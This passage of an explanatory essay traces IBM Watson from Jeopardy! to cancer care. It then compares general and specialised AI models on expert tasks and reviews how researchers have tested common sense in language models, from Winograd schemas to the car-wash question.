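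Next it searched its texts and collected candidate answers, often several hundred. At this stage, the right answer only had to be somewhere on the list. The show's format helped a great deal, because *Jeopardy!* answers are usually names or short phrases. IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the correct answers in one sample were titles of Wikipedia articles.

Then Watson scored the evidence for each candidate. In an example from the team, the clue is about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and a sentence in one of Watson's texts states that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that only counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon equal support. Another scorer, which compares the grammar of the clue and the sentence, gives Nixon more support because he received the pardon. Watson had many such scorers, including ones that checked dates, places and types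 of answer.

Finally, a statistical model combined the scores into a single confidence for each candidate. The team had trained this model on thousands of old clues with known answers, so it gave more weight to the most reliable scorers. Watson pressed its buzzer if the best candidate's confidence was above a threshold. The threshold changed with the state of the game, since a player who is far behind has to take more risks.

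The threshold mattered because a *Jeopardy!* player loses money for a wrong answer and nothing for staying silent. According to the team, winning human players typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85% to 95% of those right. Watson could match them without answering every clue, as long as it could predict which ones it was likely to get wrong. It also pressed the buzzer extremely quickly, and Jennings and Rutter probably knew most of the answers too, so the margin of victory partly reflects reaction time. The practice games are a better guide. Watson won 71% of the 55 it played against strong former contestants in late 2010.

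### Toronto

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. The answer is Chicago, for O'Hare and Midway. Jennings and Rutter both got it right, but Watson answered "Toronto", followed by a row of question marks.

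Most people would rule out Toronto from the category alone. Watson treated the category as one piece of evidence among many and gave it little weight, because the team had found that *Jeopardy!* categories are often jokes or loose hints. Watson's texts even contained some evidence that Toronto is American, since some small American towns share the name and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. Toronto also has an airport named after a flying ace, though he earned his fame in the First World War. Watson had no step at which one plain fact could overrule these partial matches.

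Watson's confidence estimate did work. Watson gave Toronto only about 14% and Chicago about 11%, too low for it to have answered an ordinary clue, but every player has to answer the final one. The mistake cost Watson only the $947 it had bet, out of more than $36,000.

A less famous mistake is closer to a failure of common sense. Contestants had to name the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. Watson answered "leg". Eyser had lost a leg and competed with a wooden one, so Watson had found the right passage. But it lacked the knowledge that having a leg is normal and missing one is odd, which writers rarely state.

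### From the studio to the clinic

IBM soon looked for other uses for Watson and chose medicine as one of the first fields. This seemed a natural choice because doctors cannot read all the new research in their field, and a system that had searched a library for quiz answers might also search the medical literature for treatments.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012. Their Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to read patients' records, recommend treatments and find suitable clinical trials, beginning with leukaemia. By 2016 the hospital had spent about $62 million on outside contractors, mostly IBM and the consulting firm PwC, and no doctor was using the system in routine care. Auditors from the University of Texas System, which runs the hospital, criticised how the hospital had awarded and extended the contracts, and noted that the advisor did not work with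 its new electronic records. Matthew Herper's 2017 report on the audit in *Forbes* said the hospital had put the project on hold.

The auditors explicitly gave no opinion on Watson's scientific merits, though news stories often cite this audit as proof that it didn't work. George Simon and other doctors on the project later published better evidence in *The Oncologist*. When the system extracted clear-cut facts from patients' records, such as the diagnosis, it was right 90% to 96% of the time. For facts that depended on time, such as when a treatment had started and stopped, its accuracy was only 63% to 65%. MYCIN's builders had warned that their method suited a snapshot of a case better than one that develops, and Watson had the same difficulty despite using entirely different technology.

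IBM's commercial product, Watson for Oncology, was a separate project with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the system listed possible treatments, marking each as recommended, one to consider or one to avoid. IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries.

Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated IBM's Watson for Oncology in 2017 and 2018. They found that its recommendations were based largely on the judgement of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Internal IBM documents showed that these doctors had trained it mainly on invented cases, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. In one example from the documents, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. The hospital replied that this came from testing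 and that no real patient had received the advice.

The system's agreement with local doctors varied widely between studies. In Bangalore, a panel of cancer doctors agreed with it in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, counting both treatments it recommended and those it listed for consideration. At a hospital in South Korea, its top recommendation matched the treatment colon cancer patients received only about 49% of the time. These figures don't show whether the system or the doctors were right, because disagreement may reflect local insurance coverage, drug availability or a different medical tradition, and neither study measured whether patients lived longer.

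This difficulty in judging results is the main difference from the quiz. Each *Jeopardy!* clue has one accepted answer, and IBM had many thousands of old clues to train and test on. A cancer patient may have several reasonable treatments, and the outcome of the chosen one may take years to appear, while the outcomes of the others remain unknown. Because IBM had so few answers to learn from, it used the preferences of one hospital's experts instead.

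A quiz clue is one well-edited sentence that contains everything a player needs, whereas a hospital record may run to hundreds of pages of abbreviations, copied notes and contradictions. Watson won at the quiz by skipping the clues it was unsure of, but it could not rely on confidence in the same way in medicine, because the patients it was unsure about might well be those for whom a doctor most wanted help.

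Text is also better evidence for quiz answers than for medical ones. If thousands of documents connect a name with a date, the connection is probably right, which is enough for a quiz. But the number of articles that mention a drug is a poor guide to whether it works, because one careful trial can outweigh a hundred earlier papers.

### Why these problems were winnable

Chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* all have fixed rules and a clear score, and a program's attempts at them require only computing time and harm nobody. Deep Blue tried out moves inside its search, AlphaZero played whole games against itself, and Watson's team could run thousands of old clues through the system and count the correct answers after every change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts this with law, where a program can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which ones are good.

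Fixed rules and a clear score do not by themselves make a game easy to automate. Football has both, and in 1997, the year of Kasparov's defeat, researchers held the first RoboCup, a football tournament for robots. Their long-term goal is a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human world champions by 2050. The robots have to see, run and keep their balance, and practising on a real pitch is slow and damages them. Chess programs surpassed the human champions within a decade of 1997, but robots still cannot compete with professional footballers.

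The three famous wins are also a poor sample of expert tasks, because the companies involved chose the contests. Each contest had to be hard enough for people to impress an audience, it needed a champion to beat and a referee to declare the winner, and the engineers had to believe they might succeed. Most expert work, such as settling a divorce or running a school, fails at least one of these conditions. Publicity skews the record further, because a win over a champion makes headlines, while a research project that runs out of money usually does not. Watson's work in cancer care went badly, and it is in the record because Watson was already famous. IBM chose cancer care for its importance and its market rather than for having rules and a score, so it resembles ordinary expert work more closely than any of the games.

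## Comparisons of general models with specialised ones

In the early 2020s, large language models made it possible to test properly whether a specialised system beats a general one at an expert task. Before then, no general model could attempt most expert tasks.

The specialised model in these comparisons is usually a language model too. Its developers either train it from scratch on texts from one field or, more often, *fine-tune* a general model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. A fine-tuned model is only partly specialised by the definitions used here, because it can still do other things.

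### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of the time. On multi-step arithmetic questions about company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was probably much larger, though OpenAI has never published its size. The financial text may well have helped BloombergGPT, but not enough for it to match GPT-4.

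The results in medicine were closer. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% in 2023 on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then reached 90.2% with GPT-4, without any medical fine-tuning. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* explains that their method, Medprompt, changes only what happens when someone asks a question. It looks up similar questions as examples, has the model write out its reasoning, repeats the question with the answer options in different orders, and combines the results.

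General models did better on medical exam questions than on some other medical tasks. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million weights substantially outperformed large general models given just instructions and a few examples. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 beat every medical language model in the comparison. But on one set of texts about diseases, it scored 71.3 out of 100, against 90.0 for the best existing system.

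General models have mostly stayed ahead of medical ones since then. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on text from real clinical practice, and the best medical model came 14th. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models and found that the general ones consistently did better.

Medical fine-tuning can still be useful. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* notes that the models in such rankings also differ in age, amount of training and overall ability. A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it was made from, and *Medmarks* (2026) found that the medical models did better on most of its datasets in this comparison. However, in *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma-27B did worse on general tests than the Google model it was made from. Specialising therefore improves a given model in its field, but the best general models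 are usually far enough ahead to do better anyway.

Results for medical images are similar. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the kinds of image they had trained on, but general models frequently caught up after modest extra training.

### Opposite verdicts on OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a language-model service that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool, UpToDate, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores from the version published in *Nature Medicine*. Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam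 questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from doctors. A reviewer of the first version wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the study had "fundamental flaws".

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In it, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

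This result warrants caution. The 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, while Vishwanath and colleagues had taken their doctors' questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, though under a plan agreed with the researchers. Only about 1% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Raters also tended to find longer answers more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

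Still, OpenEvidence also came out ahead among physicians who had no account with it, and on questions from HealthBench, a public collection of medical conversations made by OpenAI. Vishwanath and colleagues had also used HealthBench. Researchers usually score it by checking each answer against a list of points written by doctors, whereas Feng and colleagues asked doctors which of two answers they preferred. The two studies also used different model versions, but the difference in grading may be enough to change the winner. Neither result settles which system is better for patients, and Spichak, reporting on the controversy for the medical publisher JMIR, found little independent evidence on that question.

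### Programming contests

Programming contests avoid the problem of grading, because a judge can run each program to see whether it works. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a specialised system with a general one at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

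OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving its general model o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit. For each subtask, the system generated 10,000 programs. It ran them on random test inputs it had written and grouped the programs whose outputs matched on every input, since these were probably versions of the same solution. It then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones, starting with the hardest subtask.

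At the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi competed live and scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection procedure had often missed good programs that the system had written.

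OpenAI later ran its next general model, o3, on the same problems. It generated about 1,000 programs per problem, without dividing the problems into subtasks, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. It scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit. While reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and checked its faster program against it. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, without anyone designing the step.

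Ratings on the contest site Codeforces separate the effects more clearly. The general o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised that to 1807, and adding the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724, above 99.8% of competitors. Specialising therefore gave a large advantage over the original model, but the next general model scored higher still. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, since o3 also had much more training, presumably including plenty of programming.

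A specialised model again did well in 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general Nvidia model on solutions to contest problems and ran it during that year's Olympiad. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant, in an unofficial, unsupervised run that used up to 760 high-end AI chips.

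Even this result does not clearly favour specialisation. The solutions used for the fine-tuning came from GLM-5.2, a general model from another company. With one attempt at each problem from the 2025 Olympiad, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points, while the specialist trained on its solutions earned 59.4%. The specialist's winning score depended heavily on generating many programs and improving them over several rounds. Without a run of GLM-5.2 using the same method and hardware, we cannot tell whether the fine-tuning was necessary. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues had already reached the gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with a general model and an elaborate selection method (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025).

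### Chess, tools and cost

Specialised chess programs have been far stronger than general language models. In August 2025 the Google-owned site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models, which had to play without help from chess programs. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 while commentating, which is the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, a specialised chess program, is rated at around 3600. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is *D* points weaker can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game. With a gap of 2,400 points, the weaker player can expect to score about one point in a million games.

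A general model that can run other software can play strong chess by starting Stockfish and copying its moves. To the user, the combination is general, since the same system also answers letters and writes code, but the chess skill is still in the specialised program. The same is true when a language model uses a calculator. The distinction matters for explaining why machines are good at chess, because the general model contributes almost nothing to that skill, though it hardly matters to somebody who wants to get work done.

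The distinction is also unclear because some specialised systems are built on general models. Doctorina, the subject of *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), is a medical product that combines general language models with software that guides the consultation. The paper cites an evaluation in which clinical systems of this type were modestly more accurate than the models alone but, in some settings, processed over ten times as much text and took more than twice as long.

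Lower cost is often a better reason to specialise than higher quality. Ficek and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model that uses 3 billion of its weights at a time. With one attempt per problem, it scored 48.5% on the 2025 Olympiad, slightly more than the 45.5% scored by a general Nvidia model that uses 55 billion. *LiveMedBench* likewise found that medical models did well for their size. A hospital that has to sort a million documents on its own computers may reasonably prefer a small specialist to a better general model.

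### The no-free-lunch theorem

Advocates of specialisation often appeal to a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns searching for good solutions. Let *X* be a finite set of possible solutions and *Y* a finite set of scores, so that a problem is a function *f* that gives each solution a score. A search algorithm tries *m* different solutions one after another, and may use the scores so far to choose the next one. Write *d* for the sequence of scores it sees. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, and any *m*,

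Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible function *f* from *X* to *Y*. Averaged over all problems, the two algorithms are equally likely to see any given sequence of scores, so neither is better.

Suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Whatever order you open the boxes in, you find your first coin in the first box you open in four arrangements, in the second in two, and in the third in one. In the remaining arrangement, all the boxes are empty. No strategy improves on this, because you can't infer the contents of one box from those of another.

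In real problems, though, what you have seen usually tells you something about the rest. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and a grammar learned from one book works for the next. Mathematicians later showed that, when all the problems in a smaller set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if reshuffling the scores in any one of them always gives another problem in the set. Photographs fail this condition because shuffling a photograph's points produces noise rather than another photograph.

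Almost all the rules that the theorem averages over are noise. An input of 20 binary digits can take 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, values, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible yes-or-no rules for such inputs. Fewer than 2^1,000 computer programs are shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so hardly any of the rules have a short description. The rest are essentially arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn.

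A learner that exploits the regularities of the real world can therefore outperform other learners at medicine, law and programming at once, while doing worse only on noise. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but it doesn't imply that medicine and law need separate systems.

### Sutton and Drexler

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued by contrast in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that use ever more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he said researchers kept building in their own understanding, which helped for a while and then held them back. A later example is o3, which beat o1-ioi, a system that used a hand-designed procedure.

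Sutton's essay is about methods, though, and a general method can still produce specialised systems, as AlphaZero's did.

K. Eric Drexler argued for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task, instead of one agent that does everything. Developing a new AI system is also a series of tasks, such as collecting data, designing a network and testing it, and services could take these over. The collection as a whole would then be general even if each service was narrow, because it could produce new services as needed. He also thought that bounded services would be easier to test and control.

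Events have only partly supported Drexler. He was right that a general model need not be an agent with its own goals, and companies do sell AI as a service. But the same few general models now provide many of these services, because learning one text task turned out to help with so many others. Most of the specialised models described above began as copies of a general model.

### Is human intelligence general?

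*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) is the latest defence of specialisation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is a co-author. The paper starts from the claim that human intelligence isn't general either. It argues that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that they don't notice what they are bad at. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

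Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop aiming for "artificial general intelligence". They propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns. They expect such systems to specialise. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and they doubt that one system could match the best specialists at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry.

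They cite the no-free-lunch theorem for this, but their stronger argument is that a system with limited capacity has less for each task as it takes on more of them, and that training on one task can damage performance on another. MedGemma's losses on general tests are an example. How strong the argument is depends on how much the tasks have in common, and contest programming and medical questions evidently share enough for one model to do both well. They also allow that a general system might match a specialist if it developed specialised parts internally. That exception makes the prediction hard to test, since almost any successful general model could be said to have such parts.

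LeCun had made the claim about human intelligence on a podcast in December 2025, and it led to a public argument with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

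"Enough time" is a large assumption. Carlsen could in principle carry out Deep Blue's search with pencil and paper, but at one position a minute, the 36 billion positions Deep Blue could examine for a single move would take him about 68,000 years. Goldfeder and colleagues object more generally that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but nearly all of those problems are noise, as with the no-free-lunch theorem, so being unable to learn them is hardly a limitation.

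Much of the dispute is about what "general" means. LeCun judges human generality against all possible tasks, and Hassabis judges it by what people could learn under ideal conditions. Neither standard helps much in deciding whether a hospital should buy a medical model or a general one, because that depends on the range of tasks the hospital has.

Specialised systems did succeed before general ones, as Deep Blue and MYCIN came decades before GPT-4. But general models now do many expert tasks, including answering medical exam questions and winning programming contests, often better than systems built for the purpose. In robotics, a general model called π0.7 has matched specialised models on some tasks. Machines don't need to be narrow to have expertise, so narrowness can't explain why they acquired it before common sense.

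## Tests of common sense in language models

Exams and contests made it fairly easy to see that general models had acquired expertise. Common sense has no such exams, so researchers have had to invent tests of it. They have written well over a hundred since 2010, and the best known is about pronouns.

### One changed word

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 and described it at length with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains this sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators.

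Grammar can't account for the switch, because the two sentences have the same structure. The reader has to work out whose attitude would explain the refusal. A council has a reason to refuse a permit if it fears violence or if the demonstrators advocate violence, but the demonstrators' own fear of violence gives it no such reason. People seem to do this so quickly that they don't notice the pronoun was ambiguous.

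A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, identical except for a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. In Levesque's standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase).

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern expected such pairs to defeat any program that only counted which words occur together. They excluded sentences that word associations could settle, such as one about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Examiners would also pick one sentence from each pair at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right for exactly one and scores 50% on average, no better than guessing. People got 92.1% right in one study of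 143 schemas.

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour. He gave up on one that said Tom's books are full of mistakes and "some of them" are quite foolish or, in the other version, quite worthless. "Them" was meant to refer to the mistakes in the first version and the books in the second, but people talk about foolish mistakes far more often than foolish books, so a program could get the first version right from word associations alone. The standard collection has only 273 sentences.

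### How the test fell

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun problems, most of them from published books and articles. The best program got 58% right, and most of the others, which relied on hand-coded knowledge, did no better than chance.

Language models passed the test three years later, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-workers fine-tuned Google's language model BERT on pronoun questions and scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences. By November another group had reached 90.1%.

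That group, led by Keisuke Sakaguchi, suspected that the models were exploiting patterns in the sentences and built a larger test to prevent this. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences and used an algorithm to discard those that simple statistical classifiers could solve. On the remaining sentences, *WinoGrande* (2019) reports scores of 94.0% for people and 79.1% for the best model, RoBERTa. By 2021, a fine-tuned model had reached 91.3%.

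HellaSwag (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) went through the same cycle. It gives the start of a video caption or a how-to article and asks which of four endings comes next. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and Zellers and colleagues kept those that fooled another model but not people. People got 95.6% right. The best model, a version of BERT, got 47.3%, and guessing would get 25%. Zellers and colleagues estimated that without better algorithms or hardware, reaching the human level would take a billion hours on a graphics chip. Less than four years later, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4.

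Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which partly judges their own work. They concluded that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to mark, as they intended, but inadequate as a test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would only inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques". Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense, because researchers can always train a model on more questions of the same kind.

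That argument is strongest against models fine-tuned for the test. It is weaker against GPT-3, a general model that scored 88.3% in 2020 without such fine-tuning. GPT-3 also had no hand-entered everyday facts, unlike Cyc, but it was trained on a large amount of web text, which may have included the test.

### Flaws that raise scores and flaws that lower them

The Winograd sentences had been online for years, and many ended up in training data, so a model may simply remember the answers. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found 58.2% of them in RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models. WinoGrande is less exposed because its creators kept the answers to the final test private.

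Clues in the wording also raise scores. In one Winograd sentence, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. Because people seldom repair trees but often repair roofs, a model can work out what "it" means from word association alone. A later check found 37 such sentences among the 273. The problem was much worse in SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, where BERT had mostly learned to tell human writing from machine writing. BERT scored 86.7%, close to the human level. When Zellers and colleagues deleted the opening of each story and left only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. It scored 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending.

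HellaSwag was meant to fix this. However, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), an audit of common-sense tests, criticises it for nonsensical text and for questions that a model can answer without reading the opening.

Faulty questions can lower scores, because a sensible answer may not match the official one. In one WinoGrande item, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the model must choose which of the two were square, although the sentence already gives both shapes. Another, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard for anyone to follow. Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of the 1,267 sentences in the part of WinoGrande that researchers commonly use. Some had grammatical errors, and in others word association gave the answer away, which can raise scores.

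Even the human score that models have to match is uncertain. People's published scores on Winograd-type sentences range from 86.5% to about 96%, depending on who took the test and how. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists inconsistent human baselines, leaked answers and reliance on multiple choice among the common faults of reasoning tests. Davis counted 139 common-sense tests in a 2023 survey and concluded that they were often flawed and that there was no reliable way to measure how much common sense AI systems had.

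### Three tests that people recently led

By 2024 models were close to the human level on most of the older tests, so researchers looked for questions that people still answered better. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduces SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions on space, time, social situations and verbal traps. In one published example, Beth drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while a crispy egg is frying in it, and the question is how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none because the ice has melted, although the numbers in the question suggest a calculation.

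Each question has six options. The reported score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Nine people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025, according to earlier and later versions of SimpleBench's leaderboard. Doroshenko, who tracks AI leaderboards in a newsletter, recorded a new best model score of 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable in June 2026.

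The best models may since have overtaken people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) describes a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. Tabbit, which sells a web browser, marks these figures as unverified, and SimpleBench's own introduction still puts people ahead. A three-point lead would mean little in any case, because the human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, and chance alone could easily move it by five points either way.

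The standard instructions also help the models by telling them to pick "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint when the mistake to avoid is doing arithmetic about ice that has melted.

ClockBench, which Alek Safar released in September 2025, is a narrower test in which models tell the time from pictures of analogue clocks, some with unusual faces. They also answer follow-up questions, such as what the time would be in another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* gives the first scores as 89.1% for people and 13.3% for the best model. When people were wrong, they were typically out by about three minutes, while models were out by an hour or more.

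Scores rose quickly from that low start. An undated leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, from November 2025 or later, lists a model from Alibaba first with 39.4%. Its version that reasons at length before answering scored only 14.4%. Agarwal (2026) reported in April, in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored just over 50% and people scored 90.1%, citing Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The models that led SimpleBench in September are newer than GPT-5.4.

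Clock reading fits the definition of common sense poorly because schools teach it to children, although people often cite ClockBench as evidence that AI lacks common sense. The models' failures also seem to be visual. The Decoder notes that when a model read the time correctly, it almost always got the follow-up questions right too. The results therefore support Moravec's claim about perception more than Minsky's claim about everyday knowledge.

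The third test is a single question. In early 2026 a Mastodon user called Kevin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four advised walking, as *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Opper AI then put the question to 53 models, and *BrainBench* (2026) reports that most of them also gave the wrong answer. Opper had the polling firm Rapidata ask about 10,000 people too, and roughly seven in ten chose driving. Some of the rest may have clicked without reading properly, as happens with trick questions generally, so 100% isn't the right score to compare a model with.

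*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tests language models with 1,145 questions. Each asks for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and decline to produce the plan. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. Models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures in a question increased.

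These scores are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the questions to hide the trap better and kept the ones that a strong model failed. The marking is also strict. A model failed if it pointed out the problem but supplied the plan anyway, which GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did on 44.0% of the questions.

### Knowledge with gaps, or an imitation

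These results could mean that language models have common sense but sometimes fail to use it, or that they imitate the way people with common sense write. The web is full of advice to walk short distances, so the phrases "50 metres" and "walk or drive" may be enough to produce that advice, whatever the errand. Imitation could also produce correct answers to familiar questions.

Rewording a question can help show whether a model has common-sense knowledge or is only imitating text. A model that has learned that a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase should still answer correctly when the question is reworded, whereas one that is imitating should do well only when the wording resembles its training data.

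Gevers and colleagues rewrote the WinoGrande sentences so that the missing word came last. All ten models they tested scored lower on the new versions, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70% on a test where guessing would give 50%. Memorised answers explained little of the models' original scores.

The drop is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because rewriting the sentences also changed how the models were scored. For an original sentence, the researchers inserted each option in turn and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. In the rewritten sentences nothing follows the gap, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, and a model may give one option a higher probability because it is a more common word. The rewritten sentences may also read less naturally. In a sample of 100, only 85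 were accepted by all three human checkers. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

A stricter way of marking Winograd schemas gives credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. A model that always picks the trophy scores 50% on single sentences and zero on pairs. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues tightened the marking in 2021 and removed other advantages, such as training on similar questions, the scores of then-current models dropped significantly.

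With recent models, the text around the question makes the most difference. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the car-wash question under different instructions. When the instructions consisted only of STAR, a job-interview scheme in which the speaker sets out the situation, task, action and result in that order, the model correctly answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and again in all 100 trials of a further test. When the same scheme was part of the longer instructions for a commercial product, the model was right in 6 of 20 trials with one version and in none with another.

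A model that gives the right answer 100 times out of 100 evidently has the knowledge it needs, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its wrong answers under other instructions. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that models could often supply the underlying facts when asked about them without the misleading task. But they followed up only on questions where the model had identified the problem and gone along with the plan anyway, so correct answers about the facts were to be expected.

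People have lapses like this too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Similarly, a model that tells someone to walk to the car wash may have common sense but fail to apply it.

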